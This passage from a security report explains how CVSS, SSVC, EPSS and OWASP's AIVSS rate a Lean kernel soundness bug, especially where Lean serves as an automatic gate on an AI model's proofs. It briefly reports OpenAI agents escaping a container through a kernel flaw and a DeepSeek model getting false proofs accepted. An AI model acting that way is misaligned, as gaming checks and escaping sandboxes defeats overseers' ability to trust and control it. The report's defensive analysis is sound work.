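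Artifactory mainly stores and delivers software packages. OpenAI had made it part of the sandbox by blocking agents' direct internet access and letting them fetch things through the Artifactory server instead. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment. It now requires virtual machines, with two separate layers of network restrictions around them, for high-risk and untrusted code from its models. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that such code can reach. An adopter deciding which bug reports to follow could start with the services its agents' code can reach, since a flaw in any of them may be as useful to an agent as one in the sandbox itself.

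## How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

The two Artifactory flaws that Spain's cybersecurity institute listed in July had scores of 8.8 and 7.1. These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST owns and maintains. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), the payment card industry's rules require merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more.

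The Lean kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", now CVE-2026-72844, has two published scores. Brossard (2026) rated it 7.1 (High) in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a post to a security mailing list on August 2. The CNA VulnCheck rated it 6.8 (Medium) in the record that appeared on August 20 (NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*). They agree on almost everything except whether to count harm to those who rely on Lean's proofs. Brossard's 7.1 also appears to be a miscalculation.

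### The base score in version 3.1

Brossard used CVSS version 3.1, from 2019. An assessor rates a flaw on eight metrics. Seven of the ratings have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, determines which formula applies.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
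| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody other than the attacker has to act | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged, Changed |
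| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information gets out | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far people can no longer trust the data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the software stops working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A security authority is anything that sets and enforces access rules, such as an operating system or a sandbox. If code escapes from a virtual machine and reads the host's files, the scope has changed.

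The weights for the first four metrics give a measure of how easy the flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability give the impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

One High rating makes the ISS 0.56, two make it about 0.81 and three about 0.91, so each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. The impact then depends on the scope:

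- Scope unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

If the impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise:

- Scope unchanged: Base score = Roundup(Impact + Exploitability)
- Scope changed: Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability))

Roundup rounds a number up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. The score cannot exceed 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

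None of the CVSS metrics measures how likely a user is to hit the flaw by accident, so a low chance of that doesn't lower the score. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's weaknesses. If an exploit works every time, its complexity is Low, however much skill it took to devise. In this respect CVSS suits guardrails better than the risk ratings on Rocq's list of bugs, many of which depend on how likely someone is to trigger the bug by chance.

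The weights come from expert opinion. A group of specialists at FIRST rated real vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores fitted those ratings. They tolerated deviations of up to half a point, so a flaw they considered high could score from 6.6 to 9.3. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a 2022 draft from the US standards institute NIST, found that the fit was closer than this, with scores differing from the specialists' opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

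A score of 7.1 therefore means that specialists consider flaws of this kind worse than those that score 6. It isn't a probability of harm. Most flaws with a score never lead to a known attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of CVEs with known exploits at three to five per cent.

### The arithmetic for Lean's kernel bug

Assessors write their ratings as a string of abbreviations called a vector, in which AV:L means a Local attack vector. Brossard rated the attack vector Local and user interaction Required because the victim has to build or check the malicious project. Attack complexity is Low because the exploit works reliably, and the privileges required are None because anyone can publish Lean code. The integrity impact is High, since an attacker can "prove" any statement. The confidentiality and availability impacts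 are both None, since no secrets leak and nothing stops working. Brossard rated the scope Changed because the bug compromises outside systems that rely on Lean's proofs.

These are calculations made here, using FIRST's formulas:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.9928
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.8346
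- Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (3.9928 + 1.8346)) = Roundup(6.2936) = 6.3

Brossard's own ratings therefore give a score of 6.3 (Medium), not 7.1. The same steps reproduce the 6.4 that FIRST's guide gives for an old flaw in the MySQL database, where the scope also changed. Brossard may have used a different rating for user interaction when calculating the score. If nobody but the attacker has to act, exploitability rises to 2.5151 and the score is exactly 7.1. The post does not explain the 7.1, so this is a guess.

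If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.5952. Adding the exploitability gives 5.4298, which rounds up to 5.5. Counting the harm to outside systems therefore adds 0.8 points to this bug's score in version 3.1, but the rating is Medium either way. Brossard rated the bug High and VulnCheck rated it Medium, but the High seems to have been a slip. They disagree about the bug's scope rather than how bad it is in general.

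### Whether harm to those who rely on a proof counts

VulnCheck used version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the scope metric with two sets of impact ratings. One set covers the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA, for confidentiality, integrity and availability). The other covers subsequent systems, meaning anything outside the vulnerable system that suffers harm (SC, SI and SA). An assessor no longer has to combine both kinds of harm in one set of ratings.

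Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into Passive, such as opening a compromised web page, and Active, such as dismissing a security warning. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers conditions that arise from how the software happens to run, for example when an attack succeeds only if two events occur in the right order.

Most of VulnCheck's ratings for the Lean bug match Brossard's. The attack vector is Local, the complexity is Low, and the attacker needs no privileges. User interaction is Passive, and there are no special attack requirements. The integrity impact on Lean itself (VI) is High, and the other two impacts on it are None. But VulnCheck also set all three impact ratings for subsequent systems to None, whereas Brossard gave the effect on outside systems as the reason for changing the scope.

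The scores are hard to compare because version 4.0 has no formula like the one above. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, and experts compared the groups to rank them by severity. A flaw gets its group's score from a lookup table, minus a small deduction if its ratings are milder than the worst in the group. One odd result is that VulnCheck counted less harm than Brossard but arrived at a higher score than Brossard's vector actually gives. If VulnCheck had rated the effect on the integrity of subsequent systems as High, the bug would have moved into a more severe group.

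FIRST's guidance supports both assessors. According to the 2019 guide, the scope changes if a flaw in a component that provides "connectivity, protection, or authentication services" affects components under another security authority. The guide's examples are routers, firewalls and authentication managers. A proof checker that decides which code a company may install does much the same job as a firewall, so Brossard's rating makes sense for that use.

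But the same guide advises against changing the scope when only users are harmed, because users are not components. It also tells assessors to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. Suppose a flaw in a web server reveals the administrator's password to a stranger. An assessor who doesn't know whether the stranger can reach a login page should count the leaked password, but not what the stranger might do after logging in. Similarly, a false theorem can do great damage if somebody acts on it, but an assessor who knows only Lean cannot tell who will. Brossard's own examples were also conditional. If engineers used Lean to certify security products, for example, the bug would undermine their proofs until somebody rechecked them.

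The rating also depends on how an adopter sets up the software. In version 4.0, software that serves only one other system counts as part of that system, as in FIRST's example of a database that only a smart speaker uses. If a company runs a copy of Lean solely to approve its agent's code, Lean and the approval program may together be the vulnerable system. A wrong approval then damages that system's integrity, an impact VulnCheck has already rated High. Also counting the wrong approval as harm to a subsequent system would overrate the bug, unless the approved code runs and causes harm somewhere else, such as on a customer's server.

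VulnCheck's rating is defensible for a record that covers all Lean users, many of whom never act on a theorem. Brossard's rating is more accurate for someone who uses Lean as a guardrail.

### Scoring a library by its worst reasonable use

People scoring libraries have the same difficulty, since the harm depends on programs that other people write. FIRST's 2019 guide tells them to assume "the reasonable worst-case implementation scenario" and, where possible, to state their assumptions. For a library that converts images, the assessor should assume that some program accepts images from strangers over a network, passes them to the library unchecked and runs with high privileges. Anyone scoring a particular product then rescores the flaw based on how that product uses the library. A program that converts only local files gets a Local attack vector, and one that never calls the faulty function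 gets a score of 0.

Lean's kernel is not quite a library, but comparator and similar tools use it in much the same way. Its worst reasonable use might be a web service that automatically checks proofs from strangers, which is plausible because comparator already has an online version. If an assessor changed Brossard's attack vector to Network and removed the user interaction, the base score under version 3.1 would be 8.6, by this report's calculation. The attack could still count as local, because FIRST recommends Local when one program receives a malicious file over the network and passes it to a separate program with the flaw. With a local attack and no user interaction, the score is 7.1.

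In both Brossard's and VulnCheck's accounts, the victim is a person who builds a malicious project or imports a malicious dependency. Neither describes an automatic checker for an AI's proofs, which would be exposed to the same bug with no person operating it.

Assessors can follow the guidance and still disagree about what is reasonable. In its guide for consumers of scores, FIRST describes the worst reasonable case as a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people typically deploy the product, not necessarily the worst imaginable one. In 2023, when Lean's developers were joking about students who might edit their own marks, an assessor could fairly have left out a hostile AI. By the summer of 2026, that omission was much harder to justify. FIRST says the base score reflects characteristics that are "constant over time", but the typical use of a tool can change within a few years.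 An old base score may therefore be worth reassessing even if the assessor made no mistake.

### Rescoring the bug for a particular adopter

An adopter can use CVSS's environmental metrics to adjust a score to its own circumstances, without waiting for somebody else to change the base score. It can replace any base rating with a modified one, for instance if nobody in its set-up has to act before an attack succeeds. It can also use the security requirements (CR, IR and AR) to state how much it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

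In version 3.1, a requirement has a weight of 0.5 if it is Low, 1 if it is Medium or left undefined, and 1.5 if it is High. The weights multiply the modified impact ratings (MC, MI and MA) to give a modified impact sub-score (MISS), which cannot exceed 0.915:

MISS = 1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA)

The modified impact is then:

- Scope unchanged: 6.42 × MISS
- Scope changed: 7.52 × (MISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9731 × MISS − 0.02)¹³

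The remaining steps are the same as for the base score, using the modified ratings.

FIRST's advice on the integrity requirement is to choose at least Medium for data that directly informs business decisions, and to go higher as the decisions become more serious. It recommends High for firewalls because their rules are sensitive. By that standard, a company that uses Lean to decide whether cryptographic code goes into a product should choose High as well. If the company keeps Brossard's ratings, the calculation made here is:

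- MISS = 1 − (1 − 1.5 × 0.56) = 0.84
- Modified impact = 7.52 × (0.84 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9731 × 0.84 − 0.02)¹³ = 5.9274
- Score = Roundup(1.08 × (5.9274 + 1.8346)) = Roundup(8.3830) = 8.4

If a program checks each of the AI's proofs without a person having to do anything, exploitability is 2.5151 instead of 1.8346. The score then rounds up from 9.1179 to 9.2, which makes the bug Critical.

The next table applies the same formulas to several uses of Lean. All the scores are calculations made here.

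| Use of Lean | Ratings that differ from Brossard's | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician checks a result that nobody will act on | Scope unchanged, low integrity requirement | 3.7 (Low) |
| No particular use, harm to outside systems left out | Scope unchanged | 5.5 (Medium) |
| No particular use, harm to outside systems counted | None | 6.3 (Medium) |
| An engineer builds each proof to approve cryptographic code | High integrity requirement | 8.4 (High) |
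| A program approves such code automatically | High integrity requirement, no user interaction | 9.2 (Critical) |
| The same program also requires a second checker that rejects the false proof | Modified integrity impact of None | 0 |

The bug is the same in every row, so an adopter can use CVSS's existing rules to record that it relies on Lean. The difference in score is big enough to move the bug from the bottom of a repair list to the top. The zero in the last row is less reliable than it looks, because a week-old version of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof.

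The 9.2 is also open to dispute. Version 3.1 treats a "user-initiated process" as user interaction, and somebody at the company presumably started the checking program, so an assessor who reads the rule strictly would keep the score at 8.4. The better reading is probably that no user interaction is needed, because once the program is running, the AI can submit a proof at any time without anyone else taking part.

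Version 3.1 also has temporal metrics, for circumstances that change over time. One of them multiplies the score by 0.95 once an official fix exists, even though adopters who haven't installed the fix are no safer. This would reduce Brossard's 6.3 to 6.0.

In version 4.0, unlike version 3.1, a security requirement defaults to High, so setting the integrity requirement to High does not change VulnCheck's score of 6.8. To record its reliance on Lean, the adopter has to change other ratings, such as user interaction or the integrity of subsequent systems. If a false proof could predictably lead to serious injuries, say because the code controls a medical device, the adopter can choose a Safety rating, which puts the bug in an even more severe group. VulnCheck could not have used that rating in its base score, because FIRST reserves it for the organisation that runs the software.

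Most people will see only the 6.8. Vendors typically publish just a base score because, as FIRST says, they may not know how customers deploy their products. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that copies and adds to CVE records, does not provide environmental scores either. As of late August, it had not added its own base score for the Lean bug. The company in the table would have to notice the record, realise that it uses Lean in an unusually risky way and calculate the environmental score itself. If its scanner sorts flaws by published score, the bug will appear among the Mediums. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using a base score alone to assess risk, but the people who set a scanner's defaults cannot know what each customer uses Lean for.

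### The same score for a less serious bug

VulnCheck scored a second Lean kernel bug, CVE-2026-72711, four days after the first. Its ratings are identical to the first bug's, so its score is also 6.8 (NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail*). VulnCheck's advisory, *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration*, credits Patrick Hulin, who found the bug that Lean's developers fixed on July 22. CVE-2026-72711 is presumably that bug, which the developers had said created no new line of attack.

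They considered the Collatz bug more serious because comparator didn't stop it. The base ratings do not show this difference. An attacker with either bug needs the victim to run some code, and can then get Lean to accept anything.

The two assessments may differ because of FIRST's rule that assessors should count only what an attacker gains by exploiting the flaw. Somebody who can already write to a file, for example, gains nothing from a bug that lets them write to it. If hostile code in Lean's process could get false proofs accepted anyway, then Hulin's bug arguably adds nothing, so its impact is None and its score is 0. VulnCheck may have compared the bug with what Lean is supposed to do rather than with the attacker's other options. That approach is also defensible. According to the record, the false proof passes the ordinary checks and uses no additional axioms, which adopters would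 want to know even if other attacks exist.

Adopters can use the environmental metrics to restore the developers' distinction between the two bugs. An adopter that runs comparator can set the integrity impact of Hulin's bug to None, which makes the score 0. It can do the same for the Collatz bug only if it also runs an up-to-date second checker. An adopter that builds an AI's files in the ordinary way has no reason to score the two bugs differently.

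Hulin's bug was fixed in 4.32.1 according to Lean's release notes, but in 4.32.2 according to VulnCheck's advisory. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) also lists 4.32.1 as affected, but this is not independent confirmation, because OSV generates its entries from the CVE record. VulnCheck may have carried the number over from the Collatz bug, which was fixed in 4.32.2 (VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*). Alternatively, 4.32.1 may have contained only part of the fix, or Hulin may have found two similar bugs. Brossard also wrote on August 2 that no stable release contained the fix for the Collatz bug, although 4.32.2 had been out for five days.

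The discrepancy does little harm here because anyone still using 4.32.1 needs the later version anyway to fix the Collatz bug. It would be worse if a record listed a still-vulnerable release as fixed, because a scanner would report nothing for adopters who had installed that release, and they would have no score to adjust.

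## Objections to CVSS and the alternatives to it

Few organisations can fix every flaw their scanners find. Sophos cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15 per cent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If a company works through its list in order of CVSS score, a Lean bug that scores 6.8 may wait behind many others, even if the company uses Lean to decide which code goes into a product.

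### Severity mistaken for risk

In 2018, Jonathan Spring and his colleagues at CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a critique called *Towards Improving CVSS*. According to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), the critique argues that companies misuse the base score by treating it as a measure of risk, when it rates only severity. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the organisation would lose. Art Manion, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, wanted to replace CVSS altogether (TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*).

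Spring's group also objected that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". Ratings such as Low and High have an order but no fixed distance between them, yet CVSS assigns them numbers and does arithmetic on them. In version 3.1, for example, one High impact outweighs three Low ones (0.56 against 0.53). The designers chose the weights to match expert opinion rather than measured losses, though this ranking may be right for most software.

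The weights matter a good deal for proof assistants and solvers because a soundness bug usually damages only integrity. By this report's calculation, a flaw that damages only integrity cannot get a base score above 8.6 in version 3.1, even if an attacker can exploit it over the internet without an account or any action by a user. A flaw that let the same attacker take over the program could score 9.8 or more. A soundness bug that damages only integrity can therefore never have a Critical base score, even if it defeats a proof checker's only purpose by making it accept false proofs.

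Dave Aitel, a security specialist, sided with Spring. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), a mailing-list discussion, he compared CVSS to a faulty method of compressing complicated facts into one number. Another participant replied that the numbers are only a shortcut for reasoning about such facts, and asked for a better alternative. Spring later worked with Peter Mell of NIST on *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, the study that found the scores close to specialists' opinions. That finding answers part of his objection, but it doesn't establish that experts can predict harm. The experts were also presumably thinking of ordinary software, where the harm from a vulnerability is rarely just a wrong answer.

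### Why curl publishes no scores

Stenberg argues in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) that no single score can fit a program with more than twenty billion installations. The base metrics cannot record that a flaw affects only an unusual platform or a handful of users. But scanners raise an alarm whenever a score passes some threshold, and some companies are contractually required to deal with such alarms within a fixed number of days.

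Curl flaws can still receive CVSS scores even though the curl team refuses to assign them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds scores to CVE records that lack them, and in late 2024 it gave a curl flaw 9.1 (Critical). The curl team had rated the flaw LOW because it needed an unusual set of circumstances. Stenberg asked CISA to reduce the score to 5.3 at most, and within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation. The team considered entering invented scores to prevent a repeat, but decided that would be close to lying.

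Several readers replied that Stenberg should blame CISA's rating, not CVSS. They have a point about the 9.1, which CISA abandoned as soon as somebody questioned it. But even careful raters would struggle to choose one score for everyone who uses curl. A member of FIRST's CVSS working group agreed in a reply to the post that this is difficult. The group was discussing how library maintainers could give separate scores for different platforms.

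Stenberg's alternative is to let the people who know the code judge severity. This works less well for guardrails because, as one reader pointed out, maintainers don't control how people use the program. Stenberg also suggests fixing CVSS by having each user or distributor set a score for its own use, or even several scores for different uses, which would suit adopters better.

### How far raters disagree

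Wunder and colleagues measured how consistently people apply CVSS. In the winter of 2020–21, they recruited 196 people who were using it to assess vulnerabilities and asked each to rate four flaws under version 3.1 from short descriptions. The study used eight flaws, divided between two groups of participants. Six of the flaws were common kinds of vulnerability, and two were weaknesses that help an attacker but are not enough for an attack on their own.

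For a malicious PDF that exploits Adobe Acrobat, about 60 per cent of the raters chose a Local attack vector and 40 per cent chose Network. Raters had the most trouble with Scope. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined Scope, roughly 60 per cent thought it was unchanged and 40 per cent thought it had changed. The agreement coefficients were between 0.04 and 0.08, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and anything up to 0.2 is very poor.

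With a 60–40 split, two raters picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time. Brossard and VulnCheck disagreed about much the same question when they scored the Lean bug, so their disagreement doesn't suggest that either was careless.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68 per cent put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity category than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed category, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The nearly even split suggests that people were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient overall.

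Years of experience with CVSS did not affect how often raters gave the answer that FIRST's examples support. Raters who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30 per cent of all raters had never read them.

The researchers chose metrics and flaws that experts had called contentious, and participants had less information than they would have at work, so raters probably disagree less about an average vulnerability than the study found. But a soundness bug in a proof checker is unusual, and most raters have much less experience with false proofs than with malicious PDFs.

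### FIRST's reply and version 4.0

FIRST agrees that a base score is not a measure of risk. In its guide for consumers, it describes base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and strongly recommends adding threat and environmental metrics. On this view, the critics are objecting to people who use the base score alone.

Version 4.0 was partly meant to make that mistake harder. A score based only on the base metrics is now labelled CVSS-B, and further letters show that a score includes threat or environmental information. FIRST also replaced Scope, which gave Wunder's raters the most trouble, with the two sets of impact ratings. According to Wunder and colleagues, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) criticized CVSS for ignoring consequences for human life, for instance when a medical device has a flaw. The new Safety ratings respond to that criticism.

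These are real improvements, but Wunder's study tested version 3.1, so it doesn't show whether they make raters more consistent. Someone scoring a Lean bug still has to decide whether to count harm to people who rely on the proofs, although that decision now comes up in a different part of the scoring.

FIRST's reply also depends on adopters doing the second step. Only 55 per cent of Wunder's participants used the optional scores at work, although 70 per cent wanted to adapt base scores with at least one of them. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, and practitioners quoted in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* defend it as the best common way to communicate severity. It may well be, but a company trying to find out whether its own guardrail is broken needs more than a shared way to communicate severity.

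### Who scores vulnerabilities in 2026

Until April 2026, the NVD aimed to score every CVE, even if the CNA had already done so, which let adopters compare two scores. But CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier (NIST, 2026). NIST, which runs the database, added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

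Since April 15, the NVD has given priority to CVEs that are in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, affect software that the federal government uses, or affect software that meets a federal definition of "critical" (The Hacker News, 2026). It still lists all other CVEs, but as "Lowest Priority". NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has supplied one, and has moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

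Sandboxes may qualify more easily under these rules than proof checkers. The federal categories of critical software include operating systems, hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines) and container environments. No category obviously fits Lean or Z3, but the general definition also covers software that performs a function "critical to trust", and an adopter could argue that a guardrail does this.

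CNAs now provide most of the scores, and CISA's Vulnrichment project fills in missing ones (heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*). When a tool's maintainers assign no CVEs, an outside organisation both writes the record and chooses the score, as VulnCheck did for Lean and Rocq. VulnCheck evidently studied the Collatz bug, since its description is detailed, but its score of 6.8 will probably remain the only one in the NVD. Because raters disagree so much, an adopter should treat a single score as one person's judgement. Anyone can email NIST to request a second score, which would be worth doing for a tool that many companies use as a guardrail.

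If nobody requests a CVE, as with most wrong answers from solvers, none of these organisations has a record to score.

### SSVC: a decision instead of a number

Spring and his CERT/CC colleagues proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out its second version. The assessor answers a few questions, each with two to four possible answers, and follows the matching branches of a decision tree. Each path ends in one of four decisions: defer the work, schedule it with normal maintenance, do it ahead of schedule ("out-of-cycle"), or do it immediately.

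Suppliers, who write fixes, use a different tree from deployers, who install them. Both trees start with whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The answer can be "none", "public proof of concept" if somebody has published a way to exploit it, or "active" if there is reliable evidence of real attacks. A supplier then considers:

- how useful the flaw is to attackers, which depends on whether they can automate the attack and how much each target is worth;
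- whether the flaw gives them partial or total control of the software;
- whether it endangers public safety.

A deployer considers how exposed its own system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how the attack would harm people and the organisation's work.

The table applies the deployer's questions to the Collatz bug for a mathematician who uses Lean to check colleagues' proofs and a company that uses it to approve an AI's cryptographic code automatically, with no second checker. The answers and decisions are this report's own judgements, and CERT/CC expects organisations to adapt its decision trees.

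| Question | Mathematician's tool | Automatic gate on AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting it? | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
| How exposed is the system? | Small, because the files come from colleagues | Open to the model, which can submit any proof |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No, because a person has to build each file | Yes, because a program checks every submission |
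| How much harm would follow? | Low | High, because customers rely on the code |
| Decision | Defer until the next routine update | Update out-of-cycle |

Three of the four answers change, although the bug is the same. SSVC can also distinguish this bug from Hulin's earlier one, which comparator stops. A company that runs comparator could rate the harm from Hulin's bug as low and delay that update.

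The company gets the right decision only if it counts the model as an attacker. Someone who considered only outsiders would call the exposure small, since the gate is on a private network. CISA publishes answers to some SSVC questions, including whether an attack can be automated, but those answers describe a vulnerability in general. For Lean, a reasonable general answer might be "no", because a person normally has to build the malicious project, but a company that copied that answer would misjudge the risk to the gate.

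Lean's developers would use the supplier tree. If they assumed that only mathematicians used Lean, they would see little value in each target and no danger to the public. If they knew that companies used Lean to approve code for medical devices, for example, both judgments could change. They fixed the Collatz bug within an hour without the tree, so it would have made more difference to a bug they were inclined to postpone.

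SSVC doesn't need a CVE, so a company can use it for a wrong answer reported on Z3's public tracker. Its questions also make people write down how they use the tool, a step they can skip with a published score. But somebody has to answer those questions, and a scanner can't do it without information about what the tool is for. Raters might also disagree about "high" harm as much as they disagree about scope. Wunder and colleagues tested only CVSS, so their study can't show which method is more consistent.

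### EPSS and attacks that nobody observes

*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* raises another objection in its abstract, which claims that CVSS scores have "no correlation" with which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, addresses this objection by estimating the probability that someone will exploit a particular CVE in the next 30 days. It does not measure severity.

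The model's developers collect facts about each published CVE, such as its age, the vendor, the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public. They combine these with records of attempted attacks, which security companies detect using firewalls, detection systems and decoy computers. They then train a machine-learning model to find which facts tend to go with attacks. Every day, the model uses the latest facts to estimate the probability that each CVE will be attacked. If two flaws have the same CVSS score but one has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.001, most companies should fix the first one sooner.

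EPSS relies on observed attacks, so it works when attackers send something recognisable across a monitored network. It doesn't work for a model that submits false proofs to a private copy of Lean, because no traffic leaves the company and the output of a successful attack looks like an ordinary accepted proof. The model might exploit the same flaw thousands of times in a month without adding an observation to the EPSS data. When DeepSeek's model got false proofs accepted during research, people found out from the published results.

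A low EPSS probability for a Lean bug therefore means that security companies are unlikely to see attacks on it. It provides almost no evidence of what a company's own model will do. Many soundness bugs have no EPSS probability because they have no CVE.

The same blind spot affects the NVD's priority for known exploited vulnerabilities and the first question in SSVC, where the answer "active" requires evidence. An adopter can partly compensate by collecting its own evidence. For example, a company could run a second proof checker and investigate each disagreement between the two. If it found that its model had exploited the Collatz bug, it could change its answer to the first SSVC question to "active", even if nobody outside the company had seen an attack.

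EPSS is more useful for sandboxes because criminals also attack the Linux kernel, so security companies may observe a kernel flaw in use before an agent tries it. But a low EPSS score is still weak reassurance. In July, OpenAI's agents used a public kernel flaw to get out of a container inside OpenAI's own systems, where outside sensors would not have recorded it.

### Scores designed for AI agents

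OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an ordinary flaw becomes more dangerous when an agent can act on it. For instance, if a flaw lets someone read a database, an agent might also understand the data and email it to a competitor.

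An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten traits of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits include how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it has a long-term memory and whether it can modify itself. OWASP then calculates:

Uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of the ten traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

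The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

It is unclear how to apply this to the Lean bug. If the assessor rates Lean itself, which has hardly any of the ten traits, the score stays close to 6.8. If they rate the agent that writes the proofs and its traits add up to 5, the uplift is 3.2 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.552 and the score is 8.4. But traits such as long-term memory have little to do with whether Lean accepts a false proof.

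A guardrail fits more naturally into the mitigation factor. In one of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. The base score is 6.9 and the traits add up to 7.5, so without safeguards the AIVSS score is 9.2. If the plant used a solver to check each of the agent's commands before carrying it out, and the assessor considered that a strong safeguard, the score would fall to 6.1. If a bug then made the solver approve dangerous commands, the factor should go back to 1 and the score to 9.2.

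AIVSS can record that a guardrail has failed, but only after somebody has worked out that the solver bug affects the water plant. It does not rate the bug itself, and a person reading the solver's bug tracker would need that rating. OWASP also recommends that when most of a score comes from the uplift, organisations should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the patch. For a broken guardrail, they should do both, because the patch makes the check work again.

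The older objections to CVSS also apply to the AIVSS formula. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the distance between 5 and 6 need not equal the distance between 9 and 10. But the formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores, which have the same problem.

Westcott's *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026) compares AIVSS with MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agents. ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, and the OWASP list covers general risks, so neither is designed to score an individual bug. None of the three has a specific rating for a flaw in a conventional tool used to decide whether to accept an AI's output.

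OWASP's project is also working on an SSVC tree for agents, which could fill this gap by including a question about whether the bug would let through something the tool is supposed to stop. The answer would often be yes if a solver wrongly returned "unsat", but it would be no if a tool rejected a valid proof. Adopters can add this question without waiting for OWASP, because SSVC lets them extend their own trees.

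## Disclosure when AI systems can read the bug tracker

An adopter can't rank a flaw, with CVSS or any other method, until it learns of the flaw. How soon it learns depends partly on whether the finder reports the flaw privately or publicly.

Most security researchers follow coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, and both sides keep quiet while the maintainers write a fix, a period known as an embargo. The finder publishes the details once a fix is out or a deadline passes. The best-known deadline is 90 days, set by Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes on day 90. For flaws that attackers are already using, the team allows only seven days, with a grace period of three more.

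The embargo gives users a chance to install a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. The embargo has a deadline because a vendor without one may never fix the flaw, and users can't take precautions against something they don't know about.

### Why proof-assistant developers work in the open

Proof-assistant developers have mostly handled soundness bugs in public. Someone who finds one posts it on a tracker or mailing list, often with a short proof of False, and the developers fix it there. Solver teams handle wrong answers the same way.

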